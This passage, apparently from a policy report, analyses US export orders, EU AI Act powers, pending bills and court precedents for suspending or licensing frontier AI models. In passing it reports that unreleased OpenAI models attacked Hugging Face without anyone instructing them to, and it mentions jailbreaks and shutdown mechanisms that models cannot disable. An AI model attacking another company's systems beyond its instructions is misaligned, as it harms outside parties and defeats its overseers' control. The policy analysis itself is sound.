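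Under the export regulations, a company can appeal an administrative action to the undersecretary who heads BIS, but the action normally stays in force during the appeal. In this case the undersecretary, Kessler, would have been judging an order his own superior had signed at the president's direction, so he could hardly have been independent.

Going to court is also difficult, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to sue a federal agency they think has acted unreasonably. A company can still argue that the department exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. FedEx tried this, complaining that the rules held it responsible for packages whose contents it could not realistically check. The federal trial court in Washington dismissed the case (*FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce*,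 D.D.C., 2020), and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2022. Anthropic would have had a better argument than FedEx that no export had occurred, but it would have faced the same narrow grounds for review.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked the court to cancel the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports Legion's claim that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the government had exceeded its powers under export law. Anthropic restored access eight days later, and Legion dropped the case (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). The court therefore never ruled on whether the order was legal, and the next developer to receive one will face the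 same uncertainty.

### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a more orderly way to remove a general-purpose model. Under Article 91, the Commission can require the developer to supply documents and information. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate the model if these don't show whether the developer is complying, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and demand access to the model, including its source code.

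Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, Article 101 allows the Commission to fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

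The developer has procedural rights that Anthropic lacked in June. Article 94 applies rules from EU product-safety law that require the Commission to state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the developer how to challenge it. The developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the measure takes effect. In an urgent case the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the decision. The Commission must share its preliminary findings with the developer before imposing a fine. The developer can challenge the final decision in the EU's courts, which can suspend a measure while they consider the challenge and can cancel or change a fine.

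| | US "is informed" letter | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing before the order | Not required | At least ten working days to respond, unless urgent |
| Reasons | Lutnick gave none in June 2026 | The Commission must state the exact grounds |
| Appeal or court review | Appeal to the head of BIS; courts hear only narrow claims | EU courts can review and suspend the measure |
| Penalty for refusing | Fines, and up to 20 years in prison for individuals who wilfully break the rules | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
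| Where it applies | Worldwide, for a US developer | The EU market |

If the Commission had given Anthropic ten working days from 12 June, the period would have ended on 26 June, the day Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to selected users. That makes the ordinary European procedure too slow for an emergency, so the urgent version matters most.

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, prefers the European approach for another reason. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that the AI Office acts on published law, whereas Trump's June executive order lets officials use a classified threshold to decide which models to preview. RUSI also finds that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access to their models because it is a regulator. The office's power to fine them should help overcome that reluctance.

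The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026, so it couldn't have used them on Fable 5 in June. By late November, the AI Office had sent its requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, but it doesn't appear to have ordered a model off the market. In the United States, the June order seems to be the only one of its kind, though outsiders can't be sure because BIS sends these letters privately. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know BIS has "tools" at its disposal if they don't follow the voluntary review process in the executive order.

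### Why a government might need to act first

Suppose an intelligence agency intercepts a message showing that a foreign group has a working jailbreak and plans to attack hospitals that night. The developer has noticed nothing, and the agency can't publish its evidence without exposing its source. Neither a review panel nor a court could respond in time. If the government couldn't order the model offline, it would have to persuade the company to act, an approach that failed in June.

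Connor Leahy, the US executive director of ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, told Axios that whoever judges AI companies must be independent of them. A company that has just launched a product is badly placed to judge a complaint about it. One source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by pausing access while it fixed the flaw.

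A mistaken order may also cost fairly little if it is short. The invented hospital model was worth $50 million a year, so a 19-day suspension would cost about $2.6 million. On Anna's estimate of the risk, the suspension would prevent only about $1 million in expected harm, for a net cost of about $1.6 million. On Ben's, it would prevent about $10 million and be well worth it. But if the order stayed in force for a year and Anna was right, the net cost would rise to $30 million. The argument for acting under uncertainty therefore supports a brief suspension much better than one "until further notice".

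The calculation leaves out how a sudden order affects people's later choices. RUSI thinks that allied countries, after their users lost a frontier model overnight, may push harder for their own models or rely more on open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. The US government would then have even less control over the models people use. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that Washington's volatile approach also undercuts global safety and governance.

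### Why such a power is dangerous

Secrecy can protect an intelligence source, but it can also hide a bad reason for an order. The administration already had a dispute with Anthropic. In February the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop contract terms limiting the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that a federal judge found this designation an unconstitutional abuse of power. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities.

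None of this proves retaliation. The administration's allies deny it, and officials told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. Singling out the model made sense if they were worried about its overall ability, but much less sense if they were worried about the particular jailbreak and other models could do the same things without one. Lutnick could have reduced the suspicion by giving reasons.

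The way the complaint reached the government is also worrying. Jassy got his warning to a cabinet member within a day because he was already on a call with the White House. Amazon develops its own AI models, and nobody has publicly explained what the other five companies told officials or what they stood to gain. They may all have been sincere, but if officials use this power in response to private phone calls, large companies have a way to hurt a rival.

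The officials may also lack the expertise to judge such a complaint. The Brennan Center reports that the administration had cut a third of the staff at the federal agency that protects critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. Adam Gleave, chief executive of the safety research firm FAR.AI, told Axios that the government's actions felt "very ad hoc". He added that people are only as safe as the least safe model on the market, so switching off one model may achieve little while similar ones stay available.

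### What would make the power safer

The two sides disagree more about who should use the power, and how, than about whether it should exist. Shortly before the shutdown, Amodei had proposed letting the government block a model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process. The Brennan Center wants Congress to establish an independent authority, and Helen Toner told Axios that the government needs an agency with enough technical skill to engage closely with developers. Kessler was less enthusiastic and told the committee that more regulation doesn't necessarily mean more national security.

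With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has begun to write a common scale for judging jailbreaks. The draft scores four things:

- how much a jailbreak adds to what people can already do with other tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack
- how easily others could find the technique

In June, the scale would at least have given both sides the same questions to answer. For example, if Haiku could do everything described in Amazon's report, the first score would have been low. But the companies are writing the scale for their own products, and someone independent would still have to do the scoring.

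Just Security recommends that the Commerce Department publish guidance on the threat and on what a company must do to remove it. If some details are too sensitive to publish, the administration could share them with the four House members, who offered to receive them in a classified meeting, or with judges, who can read secret evidence in private. Secrecy is therefore a good reason to limit who sees the evidence, but not to withhold it from everyone outside the administration.

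Congress could also borrow the EU's rule for urgent cases. The government could suspend a hosted model immediately but would have to give the developer reasons and a prompt hearing. The order could expire after two weeks unless a judge extended it. This would allow fast action in the hospital emergency while limiting how long a mistake could last. It wouldn't repay customers such as Legion for the time they lost, so the law would also need to provide compensation if the government had no good reason for the suspension.

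## Should release require government approval?

Pre-release approval is a rule or practice under which a developer may not release a model until a public authority agrees. If the government does nothing, the model stays unreleased. Claude Fable 5 stayed on sale in June until the Commerce Department ordered otherwise, but an approval rule would have kept it inside Anthropic until an official approved it. A slow or undecided government would therefore delay every model, including harmless ones.

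OpenAI openly favoured government licensing of powerful models in 2023. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the federal government later turned against regulating frontier AI and opposed states that tried to. Yet by the summer of 2026, the Trump administration was running something close to an approval system, though no law had created one.

### An order that disclaims licensing

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, gave federal agencies until 1 August to develop a classified benchmark of how good a model is at hacking. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other security officials, decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

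The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" to get the model early. The 30 days come before the partners get the model, so the public may wait longer than that. An unsigned draft had set the period at 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

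The order adds that nothing in this part authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement. Formally, a developer could ignore the framework and release a covered model immediately, though doing so might be expensive. TechTarget questions whether review is voluntary for companies that sell to federal agencies or bid for government contracts. Kessler's July remark about the export-control bureau's "tools" also sounded like a warning to companies that refuse.

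The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens could fall outside the process. Keeping the tests secret makes some sense, because a published threshold would show developers how to stay just below it. But the NSA is an awkward choice to decide which models qualify for early access, because it benefits from that access. It breaks into foreign computer systems as well as protecting American ones, and a month of early access to the best hacking model would be useful for both. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that the order treats AI as a strategic asset as well as a means of attack.

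### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone at launch. On 26 June it instead began a limited preview for a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The Center for American Progress quotes Sam Altman calling this "bad news" and saying it was happening "at the request of the US government". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the go-ahead, and OpenAI made the model generally available the next day.

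OpenAI held back its model under a process the agencies were still designing, as the benchmark and the framework weren't due until 1 August. Anthropic's Fable 5 was offline at the time because of the June order. The Center for American Progress thinks OpenAI must have taken note, which is plausible, though OpenAI might have agreed anyway to keep good relations with the government.

The 13-day delay was short and may have been useful, but nobody has explained publicly what officials checked in that time or what result would have made them refuse. OpenAI waited until officials agreed, which is pre-release approval in practice, although no rule required it to wait and a White House official had denied to CNBC that the administration approves releases.

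The August framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner asked which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing could affect safety as well as diplomacy by ending independent checks such as the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos Preview.

In late November Tam still described federal safeguards as largely voluntary. A week later, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) said that a licensing law would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Both may be right, since Tam was describing the rules and the later paper was describing how companies and officials behave. Under such an informal system, a developer can't tell whether officials are treating it like its rivals, and it has no published standard to cite if they refuse to approve a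 release.

### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have moved quickly towards letting the government block releases. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that relied on private audits and, as IAPP's *A View from DC* points out, gave no federal agency a veto over a release. Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, added an emergency power. By early December there were three serious bills, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

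| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer | Representative Lori Trahan |
| Latest step | Introduced 3 December | Draft text published 2 December | Summary published 19 November |
| Who tests the model | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent verification organisations |
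| What prevents a release | The developer has no approval yet | The model fails government standards, or the commerce secretary blocks it | The government blocks a dangerous model |

Only the MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, in which a developer needs government approval to release a model. Under the other two, the government would have to act to block a release. The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear, as in Anna and Ben's disagreement over the hospital model. If an official couldn't decide who was right, the model would stay off the market under MONITOR but might be released under FRONTIER.

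The bills also differ in who does the testing. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary of commerce would license and oversee independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that examine developers (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Under the SAFE AI Act, government staff would test models before the company deployed them, even internally. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills. They call FRONTIER, which has no binding federal safety standards, the least prescriptive.

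The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of the company's research. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. An approval rule like this would cover a model's development as well as its launch.

The emergency powers have much narrower standards. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the July version of FRONTIER let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict development that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Rep. Sara Jacobs says in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that the SAFE AI Act's emergency authority covers models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Even if Ben is right about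 the hospital model, a 1 in 10 chance of an attack in the next year probably isn't imminent. The government would need the bill's ordinary blocking power to stop that release.

That power could come late. Under the SAFE AI Act, the secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months, or in September 2028 if Congress passed the bill in March 2027. July's FRONTIER text gave officials 180 days to write each of three main sets of rules. A regulator needs time to hire staff and write sensible standards, but frontier developers may release several generations of models in the meantime.

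The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders. That describes the Hugging Face attack well, because nobody at OpenAI had told its agents to break into another company. In the invented hospital attack, the gang intended the harm, so the provision seems to fit less well and the patient's family might still have to prove negligence.

The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise due process, but whether developers get a right of appeal will depend on the details. If Congress passed a licensing law with no provision for appeals, a developer could normally challenge a refusal under the Administrative Procedure Act. A court would then decide whether the regulator had followed the law and given adequate reasons. This would be an improvement on the June export order, which the Administrative Procedure Act mostly doesn't cover. However, the court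 wouldn't retest the model, and a developer might win a year after the model was obsolete.

Any of these bills would be hard to pass soon. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that normally end debate. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. If he vetoed a bill and every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans to join them. The three bills have only one Republican sponsor among them, on the SAFE AI Act.

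### Amodei changes what he asks for

In June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the government regulate frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he says he had earlier preferred disclosure laws because nobody knew exactly which dangers would appear or how to test for them, so a detailed law written in 2023 might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He thinks the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview removed much of that uncertainty.

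His June plan would apply to models above a threshold of computing power. A qualified outsider, either a government agency or a private body that the government had authorised, would test each one for four risks:

- attacks on computer systems
- help with biological weapons
- loss of control
- automated AI research that could speed up the other three

The government could then block a model it judged unacceptably dangerous, but only because of one of these risks. Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Limiting the grounds to four risks is a good start, since an official couldn't openly block a model for giving answers the president disliked. It would help less against an official who used a real but minor hacking risk as a pretext.

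In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argued that it might even make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is under existing law.

Amodei's essay of 30 November asked for much more, setting out five principles for legislation, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises. Developers would have to assess risks when they begin training a new frontier model, before they use it internally and before they release it. Authorities, following clear procedures, could block any of these steps if the risk was unacceptable. Independent evaluators would get nearly the same access as employees. A company could also be made to stop training or deployment if its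 model reached a given level of ability without matching safeguards.

The remaining principle would make a company wait 60 to 90 days after a large advance before using the new model to improve the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself. Amodei also wanted states to be free to set stricter rules than federal law in most areas, and companies to stay liable for carelessness even if they had complied with the rules.

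Amodei's essay goes well beyond his June plan, which concentrated on release. Lawmakers should still give more weight to the bill text that Anthropic's lobbyists circulate than to an essay. Some critics think the essay asks for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Casar and Amodei disagree about whether such a model can be built safely. An approval system settles that disagreement only if officials can refuse a model permanently as well as delay it.

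### California may move first

Governor Gavin Newsom's administration published its recommendations for frontier AI on 18 November. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin calls them much stronger than anything a government had proposed before. Under the recommendations, the state could order a developer to shut down a model in an emergency, and independent evaluators would continuously oversee every major AI company. Companies would need shutdown mechanisms that their own models couldn't disable. California could also cap the computing power a company uses for AI research done by AI.

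These are emergency and oversight powers, and Wiblin's account doesn't mention routine approval of each release. They are also only recommendations to a legislature that returns on 7 December. But Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to act on them, and Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses.

Wiblin wants the plan adopted, partly because of timing. He thinks AI systems might be able to do nearly all the work of building their successors by next summer, so limits need to be in place within nine months. If he is right, the SAFE AI Act's 18 months are far too long. His forecast is uncertain, but California can act faster than the federal government either way, because a state law doesn't need the president's signature. He adds that companies can't move all their researchers out of California in a few months to avoid a state law.

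### What approval can prevent

The main argument for approval is that a lawsuit or an emergency order would come too late to prevent some harms. If a model would help somebody make a pathogen, the government needs to find out before release. This is especially true of an open-weight model, because no order can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

The best-known case of a regulator preventing such a harm comes from medicine. In 1960 a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept asking for better safety data, so the drug never went on general sale there. Elsewhere it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies. Kelsey hadn't proved that thalidomide caused birth defects when she first refused the application. She only had to find the company's evidence inadequate, because the law put the burden of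 proof on the company.

Approval can also help companies that would like to be careful. In the earlier example of two rivals with unsafe models, each released because it expected to lose customers if it waited. A rule that stops both releases would remove that fear without a pact that might break antitrust law. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other organisations, including Consumer Reports, asked for mandatory government standards, arguing that voluntary transparency covers only what companies allow. Similarly, Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that only a law could require independent monitors inside every AI company.

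A regulator also reduces the unilateralist's curse. With five developers who are each wrong 10% of the time, the chance of a wrongful release is 41%. Suppose a regulator must approve any release, reaches the same verdict on all five models, and is also wrong 10% of the time. If its mistakes are independent of the developers' mistakes, that chance falls to 0.41 × 0.1, or about 4%.

But the regulator would block a safe model 10% of the time, and its mistake would bind all five developers. Without a regulator, the public would miss out completely only if all five wrongly held back. If each did so independently 10% of the time, the chance would be 1 in 100,000. A single approval authority therefore makes wrongful releases much rarer and industry-wide wrongful restrictions much more common.

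A regulator's mistakes may not be independent of the developer's. The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees and didn't fully understand a flight-control system that contributed to both crashes. An AI regulator that relied mostly on developers' own tests would probably repeat their mistakes.

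### When a review is worth the wait

Suppose that a perfect review would show whether Anna or Ben is right about the hospital model, and that the model will be obsolete after a year. Releasing it is worth $30 million if Anna is right and loses $150 million if Ben is. If *p* is the chance that Ben is right, releasing the model at once is worth, in millions of dollars:

30 × (1 − *p*) − 150 × *p* = 30 − 180*p*

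A one-month review gives up a twelfth of the benefit but avoids the loss, so it is worth 27.5 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous. The review is better than immediate release if *p* is above about 1.6%, or 1 in 60. If the review takes six months, *p* must be above 9%, or 1 in 11. Real reviewers make mistakes, so *p* must be higher to justify the same wait.

A short review therefore makes sense for a model that informed people seriously disagree about, but a long review of every model doesn't. The regulator could exempt models that are clearly weaker than those already on sale. It would also need a rule for updates. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If each review took 30 days, a regulator could easily have been reviewing several of one company's models at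 once.

Officials also have a reason to be slow, because the victims of a mistaken approval are easier to see than the victims of a delay. After the thalidomide scandal, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that far fewer new drugs reached the market after that law, though other researchers have questioned how much of the decline it caused. An AI regulator would face similar incentives.

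Delay also matters for competition with China. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that the leading US developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A 30-day review would use up between a twelfth and a sixth of a lead that size. The delay needn't grow with each release, because a developer can train its next model while officials examine the last one. A rule against internal use could delay developers more. Four successive 60-day waits would add up to eight months if a company could make no progress without its newest model, but it could still use older models, so the loss would be smaller.

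Large companies can bear these costs more easily than small ones. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that established firms that can afford armies of lawyers will write the rules for frontier developers. As a founder he has an interest too, but his concern is reasonable. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. During such a pause, a mandatory delay would cost Anthropic less than it would cost a rival with a product ready.

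A size threshold protects small companies, but it can also exempt dangerous models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act, a narrower bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If the operator offers the system to others, the operator must also have earned at least $500 million from it the previous year. A well-funded newcomer could therefore release a very capable model and stay outside the law until its revenue met the threshold. The previous year's revenue is a poor test for approval before release because a new model has none.

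### The person who grants approval

Le Pogam also complains that Amodei wrote at length about making AI behave and nothing about the officials who would control it. That is somewhat unfair to the June essay, which asked for protection against favouritism but didn't explain how to provide it. All three bills place the new regulator in the Commerce Department. The president can dismiss the commerce secretary at any time, and in June the secretary signed the order against Fable 5 at the president's direction.

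Political pressure could also make approval too easy. In September Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". A regulator that answered to him might approve models that its own testers considered dangerous. Congress could reduce both risks by requiring the regulator to publish the testers' recommendation, with sensitive details removed, alongside the secretary's decision. The public could then see when the secretary overruled the testers, as it can when the FDA rejects an advisory committee's advice.

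Private testers and certifying bodies might compete for developers' business by being lenient. Government evaluators working inside the companies would avoid this problem, but they would be hard to recruit because few people can do the work. The testing is also getting harder. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee. A regulator with the legal power to block a release but too few people to examine the evidence would either approve whatever companies submitted or delay every release.

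Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed more extensive controls. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes her plan to have Congress approve the charter of any AI company worth $1 billion or more. Charters would need renewal every ten years, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release. Putting Congress in charge would stop one cabinet member from deciding everything, but a company's survival would depend on a vote by politicians it can lobby or offend.

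It's also unclear who would answer for a wrongful approval, since people harmed by a careless one usually can't sue the federal government. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), relatives of people killed in an aircraft fire argued that the FAA had certified the aircraft negligently. The Supreme Court rejected the claims because the law shields the government from liability for its choices about how to check aircraft for safety.

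Approval may also protect the company from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that a patient generally can't use state law to challenge the safety of a medical device that passed the FDA's full review. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it allowed a suit over the warnings on an approved drug. The rulings differed mostly because the statutes were worded differently. If Congress doesn't say whether an approved AI developer can still be liable, the hospital patient's family could spend years in court over that question. Amodei's principle that compliance shouldn't excuse carelessness would settle it if the bill included it.

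### Models that approval would miss

The executive order's review takes place before a model goes to trusted partners, so a company that keeps its model to itself has nothing to submit. The review therefore did not cover the unreleased OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July. Sponsors introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, but the bill might not have applied to the attack either, because it covers systems offered to others and incidents outside structured testing.

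A rule that applies only to release may make this worse. If approval takes months, a developer has a stronger reason to keep its best model inside the company and use it for research, where it can speed up work on the next model without outside approval. The SAFE AI Act and Amodei's November principles both cover internal use. Regulating internal use would involve the government much more in a company's daily work, and officials would have to decide when an experiment becomes a deployment.

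Congress can stop an American company from publishing a model's weights without approval, but it can't stop a Chinese company from publishing its own in China. Americans could download a foreign model while an American one of similar ability waited for a decision. The delay might still be worthwhile if the American model was clearly more capable, but a regulator that ignored what people could already download would overestimate the benefit of refusing approval.

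### Objections in court

The present system is vulnerable because no statute clearly supports it. A president can't create a licensing requirement alone. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills because Congress hadn't given him the power. Executive Order 14409 avoids this problem by calling its framework voluntary. That also makes the framework hard to challenge in court, because a company that agrees to wait has no order to contest.

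A developer could argue that its agreement wasn't really voluntary. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had notified book distributors of titles it considered unsuitable for young people and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship, even though the commission hadn't banned any books itself. The precedent would help a developer only if a court accepted that releasing a model is speech and the developer could prove that officials had threatened it.

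A licensing statute would give the government the authority it lacks, but it would also raise the free-speech question directly. American courts are very suspicious of rules that require permission before someone speaks. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* that an export licence requirement for encryption source code violated the First Amendment. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the court reached a final decision.

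Model weights have a weaker claim to protection as speech than source code does, because people don't write them by hand and can't read them to learn an idea. A model's answers look more like speech, but in 2025, early in a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. Congress would also have a better argument for restricting a model over its ability to hack hospitals than over the opinions in its answers. Amodei's four risks mostly concern what models can do, so a law based on them should be easier to defend.

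If courts did treat release as speech, an approval law would probably need the protections that the Supreme Court required for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The censor had to decide quickly, go to court to stop a film, and carry the burden of proof there. Under an AI law with those protections, the government could still hold a model back for a few weeks, but it would then have to persuade a judge to block the release. The MONITOR Act's licensing approach makes the developer wait for approval, so it would be the most exposed of the three to a First Amendment challenge if Congress didn't add such protections.

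Opponents could also argue that a standard such as "unacceptably dangerous" gives the regulator too much discretion. The Supreme Court has rarely struck down a statute on that ground. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it also allowed a private body to help run a federal telephone subsidy because the Federal Communications Commission kept control of the decisions. Private testers should therefore be allowed to advise on a release, as long as the government makes the final decision.

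California's rules must stay within the limits of state power. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let the state ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, although most of the farms were elsewhere. That decision supports a rule about which models companies may offer to Californians. A cap on research computing would be easy to defend for work done in San Francisco but much harder for a data centre in Texas. Congress could override either rule.

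## Who can challenge a decision to deny access or retire a model?

When the government refuses to approve a release, the developer can argue with the officials and perhaps go to court. The people who wanted to use the model usually have no part in the dispute, and few have a formal way to object, even though most of the harm from a wrongful restriction falls on them. They may include a security team looking for flaws in a water company's software, a researcher repeating an experiment, a foreign government, a rival business, a paying customer, or someone who has talked to the same model every day for a year.

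### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability, but shared it with selected organisations. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

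Most organisations couldn't apply for access to Claude Mythos Preview. Volunteers who maintain open-source software could apply through a separate programme, but AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) told cloud customers that their account team would contact them if they were on the allow-list. Giving priority to software that hundreds of millions of people rely on was sensible, but it also favoured very large companies. Among those with early access, Amazon and Google had invested in Anthropic, while CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security services and gained an advantage over smaller rivals. There is no evidence that Anthropic chose them for these reasons, but a rival left off the list couldn't check.

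In late April Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, for a total of roughly 120. The White House told it not to, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that officials were worried about security and thought Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reply that "compute is not a constraint".

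About five weeks later, on 2 June, Anthropic announced a larger expansion, to approximately 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries. It said it had worked closely with the US government beforehand, but neither side has explained what happened to the objection. The new organisations included Samsung and NATO, according to 9to5Mac (2026). Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations had spent the previous two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Lobbying was the main remedy available to them, and it works best for organisations that already have the right contacts.

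Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any of the new partners' software could be catastrophic, and for most of them could affect more than 100 million people. In the invented case, this test would probably admit Carla's hospital suppliers but no hospitals. Admitting suppliers makes sense for flaws in shared software, because one repair by the supplier protects every hospital that installs it, but it doesn't help with flaws in programs a hospital has written for itself.

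Access seems to have been very useful. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports Anthropic's figure that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Finding flaws doesn't fix them, and Anthropic wrote in June that checking, reporting and patching had become the bottleneck, so one effect of adding partners faster might have been a longer backlog. But it also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools, and only about 200 organisations had them.

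### Applying under written rules

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which lets vetted security professionals use its models with fewer blocks. Applicants can now read the conditions in advance. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers:

| Tier | What it allows | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
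| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks | Organisations | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | None |

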